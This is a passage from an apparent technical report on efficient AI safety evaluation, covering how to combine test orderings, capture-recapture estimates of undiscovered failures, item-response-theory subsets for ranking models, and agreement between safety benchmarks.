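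Two orderings can have low overlap simply because one of them finds few failures, so low overlap is not enough to make combining them worthwhile. Suppose another ordering starts with t7 and t8, which find nothing. Its overlap with A is 0 after two tests. An evaluator who ran t1 from A and t7 from the other ordering would find only three failures, one fewer than by running A's first two tests.

A fair comparison between using two orderings and using one also has to keep the number of tests equal. Running the first 10% of two orderings usually finds more failures than running the first 10% of one, but it can take twice as many tests. If the total is fixed at 10%, each ordering gets only half of the tests, so the relevant overlap is between the first 5% of each.

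Suppose a suite has 2,000 prompts and the evaluator can run 200. On an earlier model, two orderings each had a recall of 30% after 100 prompts and 45% after 200. If the first 100 prompts of the two orderings are all different, the combined recall is 60% divided by one plus the overlap:

| Overlap after 100 prompts from each ordering | Combined recall | Recall of one ordering after 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
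| 0.20 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.33 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 45% |

Here the combination is better only if the overlap is below about one third. If the orderings share some prompts, the evaluator can use the saved runs to go further down both lists, which makes the combination somewhat more attractive.

The break-even point depends on how quickly new failures become rare in each ordering. If the second 100 prompts had raised recall only from 30% to 35%, the combination would be better at any overlap below about 0.71. Combining orderings therefore helps most when each finds many failures early and few later, because starting a second ordering is then more useful than continuing the first.

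## Estimating the failures that both orderings missed

After running the first part of each of two orderings, an evaluator can sort the failures into those found by only the first, only the second, or both. The evaluator can't directly count the failures that neither ordering found, but the overlap gives some evidence of how many there are.

### From overlap to recall

Suppose two orderings have each found n failures and have m of them in common. Together they have found 2n − m different failures, so their overlap is J = m/(2n − m). Rearranging gives a combined total of 2n/(1 + J). The suite must contain at least that many failures, so

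recall of each ordering ≤ n ÷ [2n/(1 + J)] = (1 + J)/2

This limit holds however the orderings work, because each one missed the failures that only the other found. If they found different numbers of failures, the limit applies to their average recall.

Estimating recall, rather than limiting it, does require assumptions. If the two searches are independent and all failures are equally easy to find, the second ordering's failures are like a random sample of all the failures. The first ordering should then have found about the same share of that sample as of the whole suite. It found m of the n failures in the sample, so

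estimated recall = m/n = 2J/(1 + J)

| Overlap | Highest possible recall of each ordering | Estimated recall of each ordering | Estimated share that both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 40% | 36% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 46% | 29% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 75% | 6% |

The first two rows use the average overlaps that Luo and colleagues reported, and the third uses the minimum from Henard and colleagues.

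Low overlap proves that at least one ordering has missed failures. If both orderings find the same number of failures and their overlap is 0.25, each has missed at least 37.5% of all failures. The two together may still have found every failure. In the ten-test example, A and B do so after two tests, with an overlap of zero.

High overlap does not prove that the orderings have found every failure. After three tests, B and C have both run t1, t2 and t4. Their overlap is 1 and their estimated recall is 100%, but both have missed f7.

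### Capture-recapture

The estimate comes from *capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second group and count how many have marks. If n₁ animals were in the first group, n₂ in the second and m in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the whole population is

N = n₁n₂/m

For test orderings, each failure is an animal and each ordering is a trapping trip. The formula gives no answer when m is zero, and it can be badly off when the counts are small. Chapman's version reduces these problems:

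N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The ten-test example has eight failures, so both formulas can be checked against the true total:

| Orderings | Tests run from each | Found by each | Found by both | Found by at least one | Lincoln-Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 16 | 11.5 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | None | 24 |
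| A and B | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8.17 | 8.14 |
| B and C | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Chapman's estimate of the number of failures remaining is almost zero after two tests from A and C, when three remain, and 16 after two tests from A and B, when none remain.

Counts this small would make any estimate unstable, and the failures also come in groups. A and C share three failures only because both ran t1. If the evaluator counts behaviours instead, A and C have each found two of the four and share one. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then exactly 4 and Chapman's is 3.5, though with so few behaviours this accuracy is partly luck.

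#### What the method assumes

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) sets out the assumptions behind the basic formula. One is that nothing enters or leaves the population between the two searches. For a safety suite, this means using the same model version and scorer for both orderings. Another is that every item is equally likely to be caught.

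Orderings fit the second assumption poorly because a ranking rule usually puts a given prompt in the same place every time, whereas animals enter traps partly by chance. If both rules rank a prompt near the bottom, it has no chance of running before the cut point, and any failure that only this prompt reveals doesn't affect the estimate. This is a reason to test a random sample of the omitted prompts.

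The evaluator also has to avoid creating or destroying overlap by accident. If the second ordering skips prompts that the first has already run, and each failing prompt counts as its own failure, the overlap will always be zero. To use capture-recapture, the evaluator has to count any shared prompt for both orderings, even if the prompt runs only once.

#### False alarms and bad matches

A scorer's false alarms can inflate the estimate. Suppose two orderings each find 40 real failures and share 20, which gives an estimate of 80 failures in total. If the scorer also flags 10 safe responses in each run, with none flagged in both, each ordering appears to have found 50 failures. They still share 20, so the estimate rises to 125.

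Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this kind of inflation on the code of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used the compiled code to list every case where one file uses a definition from another, then compared that list with the results of two text searches. For the simpler search, 81.8% of the matches were genuine, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate was 1.22 times the true number. For the better search, the figures were 87.4% and 1.14.

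These ratios are 1/0.818 and 1/0.874. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by exactly this factor, however many items the other list misses. The simpler search found only 16.1% of the real uses. When both lists are incomplete, false alarms still tend to raise the estimate, but the evaluator must also consider whether the searches were independent.

### Failures that are hard for both orderings

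In the earlier example of 50 easy failures (a 90% chance of being found) and 50 hard ones (a 10% chance), two independent orderings each find about 50 failures and share about 41. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is

50 × 50/41 ≈ 61

The two orderings have found 59 different failures between them. The evaluator would conclude that about two remain, when 41 do. Each ordering's recall would also appear to be 82%, when it is actually 50%.

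Estimating easy and hard failures separately would fix this if the evaluator could tell them apart. On average, each ordering finds 45 easy failures and the two share 40.5, which gives an estimate of 45²/40.5 = 50. Each also finds 5 hard failures on average and they share 0.5, which gives 5²/0.5 = 50. But in a real run, the number of shared failures must be a whole number. If each ordering finds five hard failures, Chapman's estimate for that group is 35 when they share none and 17 when they share one.

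#### The role of covariance

Eckhardt and Lee described the underlying problem in 1985 in a different setting. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions will not fail together. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the versions tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

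Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to finding faults. Let θA(i) be the probability that technique A misses fault i, and let θB(i) be the same for technique B. For any given fault, the two techniques work independently. Averaged over all faults,

P(both miss a fault) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

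E is the average over all faults, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when faults that are hard for A to find also tend to be hard for B. In the example with 100 failures, each ordering's average chance of missing a failure is 0.5, and the covariance is 0.16. The chance that both miss a failure is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41, which gives the 41 undiscovered failures.

If the evaluator uses the same technique twice, the covariance becomes the variance of θA, which cannot be negative. Two independent runs of the same technique will therefore both miss a fault at least as often as multiplying their miss rates predicts, and more often if faults differ in difficulty. For two different techniques, the covariance can be negative, because A may be good at finding what B usually misses.

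The same quantity determines whether capture-recapture estimates are too high or too low. Writing pA and pB for the average chances of finding a fault, the estimate with many faults will be roughly

true total × pA × pB / [pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)]

Positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and negative covariance makes it too high.

#### Checkers and testers

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The final data covered 27 students who checked the code without running it and 36 who ran tests.

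In the second program, some faults were easy for one group and hard for the other. One fault was missed by 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 78% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. The covariance was −0.038. In the first program it was slightly positive, at 0.004.

Because the true number of faults is known, these miss rates also show how capture-recapture would have performed. Putting the average rates into the formula gives the following typical estimates, where the right answer is 8:

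| Pair of searches | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Two testers | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| One checker and one tester | 7.9 | 9.2 |

Two people using the same technique would underestimate the total number of faults by 16–25%. One checker and one tester would come very close in the first program and overestimate by about 15% in the second. These mixed pairs would also find more faults. In the second program, they would miss about 18% on average, compared with 25% for two checkers and 33% for two testers.

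Littlewood and colleagues then tried to predict these results from two broad types of fault. Checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved a particular kind of train route and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. From these four figures, they predicted that a checker and a tester would both miss 18.8% of the faults, almost the same as the 18.9% they calculated from all 16 individual faults. For two checkers, they predicted 20.7%, but the full calculation gave 24.4% because faults of the same type also differed in difficulty.

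An evaluator could make a similar calculation by category of harm, using results from an earlier model that was tested on the whole suite. If one ordering finds most of the privacy failures and another finds most of the weapons failures, they probably complement each other. But the calculation won't account for failures within a category that are hard for both orderings to find, so its forecast is likely to be optimistic.

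### The record in software inspections

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades. According to Briand and colleagues, Harlan Mills introduced a version in the 1970s that used artificial defects planted in a program. If testers found 8 of 10 planted defects and 40 real ones, they would estimate 50 real defects in total. This works only if planted and real defects are equally easy to find. Critics argued that planted ones are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low.

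Later researchers compared the findings of different people instead. In a software inspection, several people separately read a design, a requirements document or code and list the defects they notice. Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to such inspections in 1992. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, Eick's team studied 13 review sessions for planned software features but did not know the true number of defects. The team asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and they said yes. This is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because the inspectors hadn't seen the missed defects either.

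In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, which makes the estimates too low. They tried to correct this by grouping defects by how many inspectors had found them, and reported better estimates. Their inspectors looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text rather than real software defects.

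#### How many inspectors the method needs

Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents whose defects were already known. NASA software professionals had inspected four documents in two versions each. The researchers compared several estimators on every possible group of two inspectors, then every group of three, and so on.

The typical estimate was too low. The researchers found no estimator accurate enough to recommend for fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best of the stable estimators had a median error of more than 27%. For four or five inspectors, they recommended estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. These estimators had median errors of 5–16%. The researchers preferred the jackknife, which relies heavily on how many defects only one or a few inspectors found.

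Two searches don't provide enough data to test the basic model's assumptions. They produce three counts (failures found only by the first, only by the second, and by both), and the model has three unknowns (the total number of failures and each search's chance of finding a given failure), so it can fit almost any result perfectly. With more searches, the overlaps can reveal that some failures are much easier to find than others. But four orderings, each stopped at 10% of the suite, could require running up to 40% of it.

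#### Estimating a total or making a decision

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more positive about using two inspectors, partly because they required less precision. A team often needs to know only whether to inspect a document again. Suppose it wants to find at least 57% of the defects, and the inspectors have found 20 of 30. If the estimate is 20% too low, the team will think there are 24 defects and that it has found 83% of them. It will still be right to move on, because it has actually found 67%.

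The same error can also lead to the wrong decision. If the inspectors had found only 15 of the 30 defects, an estimate of 24 would put their success at 62.5% instead of 50%, and the team would move on when it should have inspected the document again.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty. Of the six estimators they compared, Chapman's was the most appropriate for deciding whether to repeat an inspection. It also led to better decisions than the usual practice of never repeating one.

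Chapman's formula would be dangerous in some of their settings. In one, 20 defects are hard to find and ten are easy, and each inspector finds 5% of the hard ones and 45% of the easy ones. On average, each inspector finds 5.5 defects, and about two are found by both, so the formula estimates a total of about 13. Together the inspectors have found about nine, so the team would think it had found 70% of the defects when it had found 30%.

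The review *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research* found that most papers on the method evaluated estimators, and that most of those recommended the jackknife. It called for more experience applying the method, so there was still little evidence that it improves decisions in working software teams.

### Uses on AI systems in 2026

The most detailed recent test on AI systems counted an agent's actions rather than its failures. Auditors usually rely on logs to see what an agent did, but logs can lose records. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions were missing from every log.

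For the main experiment, Theodoro recorded sessions in which AI agents worked through tickets, then replayed them in groups of 24. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions. Two kinds of log recorded the actions as they happened. A third record came from the final state of the system, which shows an action's effects unless a later action overwrote or reversed them. During each run, Theodoro shut down the logs' two relays for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in none of the three records.

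Theodoro treated the two logs as one search and the final state as the other. Of 300 planned runs, 23 were excluded because of technical problems. In 269 of the remaining 277 (97%), the 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions. Counting the excluded runs as misses would lower this to 90%. The median error was about four actions.

When Theodoro used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so their agreement on the remaining records was little evidence of what was missing. Two rankings that both rely on prompt text could have a similar weakness, because they may miss the same failures.

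#### Failures with no warning

In separate simulations on complete logs, Theodoro broke the method's assumptions one at a time. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show, the share of intervals containing the true number fell to about 19%. The intervals were hardly any wider, so an auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Another set of simulations compared ways to match records from different logs. With exact identifiers, the intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time in two environments. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did, that rate fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other, because the method sometimes matched different actions that had the same effect. An evaluator who groups failures by similarity could make the same mistake, which would create false overlap and make the estimate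 too low.

#### Security audits by language models

Researchers have also begun to use capture-recapture for security audits. Theodoro describes a 2026 method in which a language model audits a web application through several "lenses", each counted as a separate search. Another project used several judge models to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. Its confidence intervals were valid, but too wide to be more useful than counting the errors found.

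The independence of the lenses probably depends on whether they all use the same model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from a security company, compares language models with Snyk's own tool for finding flaws in code. Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the tool's reference flaws in ten of 17 categories, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It found none in four others, including cross-site request forgery and insecure transport. Snyk's tool defined the list of flaws, so these figures measure agreement with that tool rather than true recall.

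Two audits with this profile would overlap heavily in the categories they can handle and miss the other four entirely. A capture-recapture estimate would make the audits look nearly complete. Using a language model for one audit and a conventional tool for the other should reduce this problem.

### Allowing for dependence

Instead of assuming that two searches are independent, an evaluator can calculate how much the answer would change if they were not. The *odds ratio* measures this dependence. It compares the second ordering's odds of finding a failure that the first found with its odds of finding one that the first missed. Independent searches have an odds ratio of 1. In general,

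missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by first × found only by second) / found by both

If two orderings each find 40 failures and share 30, their overlap is 0.60. Each has found ten failures that the other missed:

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Estimated total | Recall of each ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 53 | 75% |
| 5 | 17 | 67 | 60% |
| 20 | 67 | 117 | 34% |

The same observed failures fit all three rows. For Theodoro's combination of logs and final state, half of the runs had odds ratios between about 0.83 and 1.29, so assuming independence caused little error. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard failures, however, the odds ratio is about 21.

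An evaluator who has run the whole suite on earlier models can calculate the odds ratio for the same two orderings on each one. The range of these ratios gives more realistic estimates for the new model than assuming independence does. The estimates could still mislead if the new model's failures differ from those of earlier models, for example because developers have fixed the easy ones.

### Estimates from repeated samples

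Shared difficulty is particularly strong when an evaluator runs the same prompts twice. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, Qwen failed on 771 prompts within five responses in one run and on 1,554 within 150 responses in the other, with 764 prompts failing in both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 1,568 failing prompts in total, only seven more than the 1,561 that the two runs found.

The long run caught 99% of the prompts that failed in the short run, and the formula gets this number by applying that rate to all failing prompts. But the short run mostly caught prompts that fail often. Both runs would usually miss a prompt that fails once in a thousand responses, and there could be hundreds of such prompts without the estimate changing much.

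If a single technique samples at random, statisticians can estimate what it has missed without comparing it to a second search. They count how many behaviours it has found only once. If most behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably many more, but if the technique keeps finding the same ones, few others are likely to turn up soon.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 randomly chosen attack prompts and the model fails on 100 of them, revealing 30 distinct behaviours. Twelve behaviours appear once, six appear twice, four appear three times, three appear four times and the other five appear more often.

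- The *Good-Turing* estimate of the chance that the next failure will reveal a new behaviour is the number seen once divided by the number of failures, or 12/100 = 12%.
- A common version of *Chao's* estimate puts the number of unseen behaviours at f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here that is 144/12 = 12, for a total of 42. It is best read as a minimum, because the sample contains little information about behaviours that are extremely rare.
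- The *Good-Toulmin* estimate predicts how many new behaviours will appear if the evaluator runs more prompts. If r is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one, the prediction is rf₁ − r²f₂ + r³f₃ − r⁴f₄ and so on. For another 500 prompts, r is 0.5 and the prediction is about five.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes between estimating how many bugs exist and predicting how many will appear in a given period. Prediction is often easier, but only over a short period. The Good-Toulmin estimate works well when the new sample is no larger than the old one. Beyond that, its terms grow quickly and alternate in sign, which makes it too unstable to use.

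These methods do not apply directly to the first 10% of a ranked suite, because the evaluator chose those prompts for their likelihood of failing. Even with random sampling, one long agent task may reveal several behaviours at once, and these may not be independent. Butterflies tend to live near one another, so Eriksson suggests treating each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as an independent sample. An evaluator could likewise treat each task as one sample and record every behaviour it reveals.

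## Small subsets chosen to reproduce a safety score

Some evaluators shorten a suite because they only want to estimate a model's score on the whole suite or its rank against other models. A small subset is often enough for this, since many prompts give redundant information about a model's overall safety.

Researchers first developed these methods for tests of ability, such as questions on mathematics or general knowledge. One early example, tinyBenchmarks (2024), estimated a model's score on a large benchmark from about 100 questions.

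### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare people who answered different questions. It assumes that each person has some level of ability and that questions differ in how hard and how informative they are. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to safety by treating models as the people and prompts as the questions. The probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

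P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall safety, b is the prompt's *difficulty* and a is its *discrimination*. Even fairly safe models tend to fail a difficult prompt. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of responding safely, and a higher a makes this chance change more sharply with θ near b.

Suppose two prompts have difficulty 0, and an evaluator gives both to a safer model (θ = 1) and a less safe one (θ = −1). On the prompt with a = 2, the models respond safely 88% and 12% of the time. On the prompt with a = 0.5, they respond safely 62% and 38% of the time, so the evaluator learns much less from it about which model is safer.

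To estimate a and b, researchers need the results of many earlier models on the full suite. They can then give a new model a few prompts and find the θ that best fits its answers.

### Choosing the next prompt

An adaptive test chooses each prompt in light of the model's previous answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, brought this idea to language models, and Spagliardi and colleagues used their method, Fluid Benchmarking, for safety. At each step, it picks the prompt with the most *Fisher information*, which measures how much an answer would narrow down θ:

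information = a² × P × (1 − P)

This is highest when the model has an even chance of passing, because the evaluator learns little from a result that was nearly certain.

Suppose three prompts have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and all have a discrimination of 2. The test starts with an estimate of 0 for θ. At that estimate, the middle prompt has an information value of 1 and the other two have 0.42, so the middle prompt goes first. If the model responds safely, the estimate of θ rises to about 0.52. The harder prompt now has a value of 0.80 and the easier one 0.17, so the harder one goes next. If the model had responded unsafely, the easier prompt would go next.

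The test can stop after a set number of prompts or once the estimate is precise enough. In one example from Hofmann and colleagues, the number of questions needed ranged from about 20 early in a model's training to over 80 midway through. But a precision-based rule can stop the test too soon. *Enough is enough* explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if ability is the sole reason that answers to different questions correlate. If two prompts are near-copies, the second adds little information, but the precision formula counts it in full.

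### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside 10 models at random, used the rest to estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination, and ranked the 10 models from a small number of prompts. They then compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. This table shows how many prompts the adaptive test needed to reach 0.90, and how well a random subset of the same size did:

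| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items needed for 0.90 | Random subset of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 (0.1%) | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 (5%) | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 (4%) | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 (6%) | 0.86 |

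A correlation of 0.90 from only six of 5,694 prompts is striking, but it leaves room for sizeable mistakes. If the safest of 10 models fell to fourth place and the next three each moved up one, the correlation would still be 0.93. A subset this small can separate safe models from unsafe ones but may put models with similar scores in the wrong order.

Repetition within benchmarks probably helps small subsets reproduce the full score. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of the prompts in AIR-Bench and about 30% of those in three other safety benchmarks were redundant. Random subsets of AIR-Bench also did well once they had about 50 prompts.

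The adaptive test had no advantage on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, it reached only 0.82 after 3,000 questions, while random subsets reached 0.90 with about 556. Spagliardi and colleagues don't fully explain this failure, but they note that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests for harmful content and still obey instructions hidden in a document. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety, and a single θ may describe them poorly.

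They also built fixed subsets, which are simpler to use because every model gets the same prompts. The best general method adds whichever prompt most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the earlier models' safety. With six AIR-Bench prompts, it reached 0.88, nearly as good as the adaptive test.

### Models unlike the earlier ones

In these experiments, the 10 test models came from the same pool as the models used to analyse the prompts. Evaluating a new model is usually harder, because its developer has probably tried to make it safer than its predecessors.

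Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a full score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks that mostly measure ability. They first chose the earlier and new models at random from the same pool. They then made the task more realistic by using the lowest-scoring half of the models as the earlier ones and the top 30% as the new ones. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for four of the methods:

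| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Main tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that was most accurate for similar models was nearly three times worse than a random sample for stronger models. The tinyBenchmarks method, which uses item response theory, lost much less accuracy, but only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) still beat the random sample on average. AIPW starts with the average of a random sample, uses earlier models' results to predict whether the sample is easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark, and adjusts for the difference. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is still about as good as the plain average.

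Zhang and colleagues also say that random sampling beats every method with twice as many questions. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points and the best method gave 2.7 with 50.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same weakness in their own method, which picks questions that predict the total score without repeating one another. With a tenth of the questions, its rank correlation was 0.95 for similar models but 0.65 for stronger ones, while random sampling stayed near 0.88. When they tested model families missing from the earlier results, the correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. A model from an unfamiliar developer therefore seems less of a problem than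 one much better than its predecessors. Their method favours questions of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may get nearly all of those right.

An adaptive test can respond by moving to harder questions, but only while earlier results show which questions are harder. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions every earlier model got wrong all receive the same maximum difficulty. A model that outperforms all the earlier ones will soon reach these questions, and the test can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with results from new models. To do this for a safety suite, someone still has to run the full set of prompts on some new models.

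### Why a good estimate can miss most failures

Suppose a model fails 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts in a suite, and the evaluator runs 250 prompts chosen at random. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 250) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The estimate will usually be between 15% and 25%, which is close enough for many purposes. But the sample will contain only about 50 of the 1,000 failing prompts, a recall of 5%. If the suite had 50,000 prompts and the same failure rate, the standard error would barely change, because it depends mainly on how many prompts the evaluator runs. Recall would fall to 0.5%, because the recall of a random sample depends on the share of the suite it covers.

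Counting behaviours instead of prompts helps only with common behaviours. A behaviour that causes 60 prompts to fail has about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, compared with 5% for a behaviour that causes only one to fail.

Six AIR-Bench prompts are enough to rank models, but they can reveal at most six of a model's failures. In the short run by Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen 2.5 7B failed 771 of the benchmark's 5,694 prompts, so those six prompts could reveal at most 0.8% of its failures.

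An adaptive test may still find many failures for its size. It is designed to select prompts that the model has an even chance of failing, so if the suite has enough of them, the model should fail about half of the prompts in the test. For a model that fails 5% of the suite, that is 10 times the failure rate of a random sample. But the test stops once it has a good estimate of the model's overall safety, which leaves most of the suite untested.

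#### Failures that don't help to rank models

The prompts that best separate models are also not necessarily the ones that reveal rare or severe failures. Under the information formula, a prompt that a model has a 1% chance of failing provides only 4% as much information as an equally discriminating prompt that it has a 50% chance of failing. The formula does not include the severity of harm, so a prompt that occasionally produces instructions for a weapon can rank far below one that often produces an insult. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced the judges' graded verdicts to safe or unsafe before their analysis, which removed information about severity.

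The fixed subsets exclude prompts whose results varied very little between models. With at most 82 models, a single differing verdict is enough to keep a prompt, so this rule removes only prompts on which every model got the same verdict. A prompt that every model answered unsafely is useless for ranking them, but it reveals a failure in each one.

When building their own benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried the prompts on a random set of models and removed any prompt that never produced a harmful answer. They reasoned that existing safeguards easily catch requests such as how to make a bomb. Without these prompts, the benchmark is better at telling models apart, but it would not detect a new model that had started answering such requests.

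A prompt with low discrimination can also reveal an unusual failure. Hofmann and colleagues found that random samples of 100 questions from one benchmark contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while Fluid Benchmarking's selections contained 0.01. Fluid Benchmarking avoids mislabelled questions because strong models do no better on them than weak ones. Avoiding wrong labels is useful, but if some otherwise very safe models obey hidden instructions in one file format, the prompts that reveal this will show the same pattern, and the method will tend to avoid them too.

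### One sample for both purposes

A subset chosen to find failures gives a misleading score if the evaluator simply averages the results. For example, prompts in the top tenth of Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking for Qwen were more than twice as likely to have hidden failures as the average apparently safe prompt.

Evaluators can correct for this if they choose prompts by weighted chance and record the weights. Suppose they make n draws from a suite of N prompts, and πᵢ is the chance of drawing prompt i each time. If zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, then

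estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of zᵢ / (N × πᵢ)

A failure on a prompt with four times the average chance of selection counts as a quarter of a failure. This weighting works only if every prompt that might fail has some chance of selection, so it does not work for a fixed top tenth.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods on image classifiers. With 200 images drawn from a set of 60,500 handwritten digits, random sampling found about 15 mistakes on average. DeepEST, a method from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) that looks for clusters of likely mistakes, found about 80 but gave less reliable estimates of accuracy. Simple weighted sampling found about 70 and estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did.

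Those results relied on weights based on the classifier's confidence. When Guerriero and colleagues instead used a measure of how unusual each image was to the network, simple weighted sampling found only about 25 mistakes. Recall was also low throughout, because the classifiers made roughly 4,400 mistakes (about 7% of the images), and even 80 is less than 2% of the total.

When failures are very rare, even estimating their rate can require searching for them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million randomly sampled runs. They studied templates for mathematics problems, in which names and numbers can be changed, and found that mistakes clustered on a few values. In one template, about 82% of a model's mistakes involved the fraction 2/7.

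Kim and colleagues' method samples more often from values that have caused mistakes, then weights the results to correct for this. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. But the method can adapt only after it has found some mistakes, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template where mistakes were too rare to study. Harmful requests may also be harder to describe with a short list of interchangeable values.

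### When a score is enough

Some decisions don't require a list of failures. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to track dozens of benchmarks throughout a model's training to see whether scores are rising or falling. Running every question each time would take computing power away from training. A customer choosing between two models may also need only their approximate failure rates.

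Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory mainly for costly benchmarks that evaluators will use on many models. They suggest that running every item may be simpler for a single evaluation or a small benchmark. They add that evaluators can use the savings to run a wider range of benchmarks, which could reveal kinds of failure the original suite doesn't cover.

A random sample can also show whether a model meets a limit on its failure rate. If 300 random prompts produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 1% of the suite. In a suite of 5,000 prompts, that still allows up to about 50 failures. This may be acceptable if the failures are mild insults, but not if one of them gives working instructions for a weapon.

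## How far different safety benchmarks agree

A handful of prompts from a benchmark can rank models almost as well as the whole benchmark. But several studies in 2026 found that two different safety benchmarks often rank the same models very differently. Nearly all of those studies compared rankings of many models. To tell whether one suite can replace another, an evaluator instead needs to compare the failures that the two suites find in a single model.

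### Agreement on rankings and agreement on failures

Suppose suite X tests requests about weapons and suite Y tests requests about private data. An evaluator runs both on three models:

| Model | Failures in suite X | Failures in suite Y | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x1 | y1 | 0 |
| Q | x1, x2 | y1, y2 | 0 |
| R | x1, x2, x3 | y1, y2, y3 | 0 |

Both suites rank P as the safest model and R as the least safe, so their rank correlation is 1. But the suites share no failures, and an evaluator who dropped suite Y would miss half the failures in every model.

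Two suites can also rank models in opposite orders while finding mostly the same behaviours. Suppose suites X and Y can reveal the same ten behaviours. In model P, X finds all ten and Y finds eight. In model Q, both find the same nine. In model R, X finds eight and Y finds all ten. The correlation between their rankings is −1, but their overlap is at least 80% in every model.

Different suites usually contain different prompts, so an evaluator can find shared failures only by counting failing behaviours instead of failing prompts. Studies that compare model rankings avoid this problem because they need only one score per model from each suite, which may be why they are much more common.

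### Four benchmarks for AI agents

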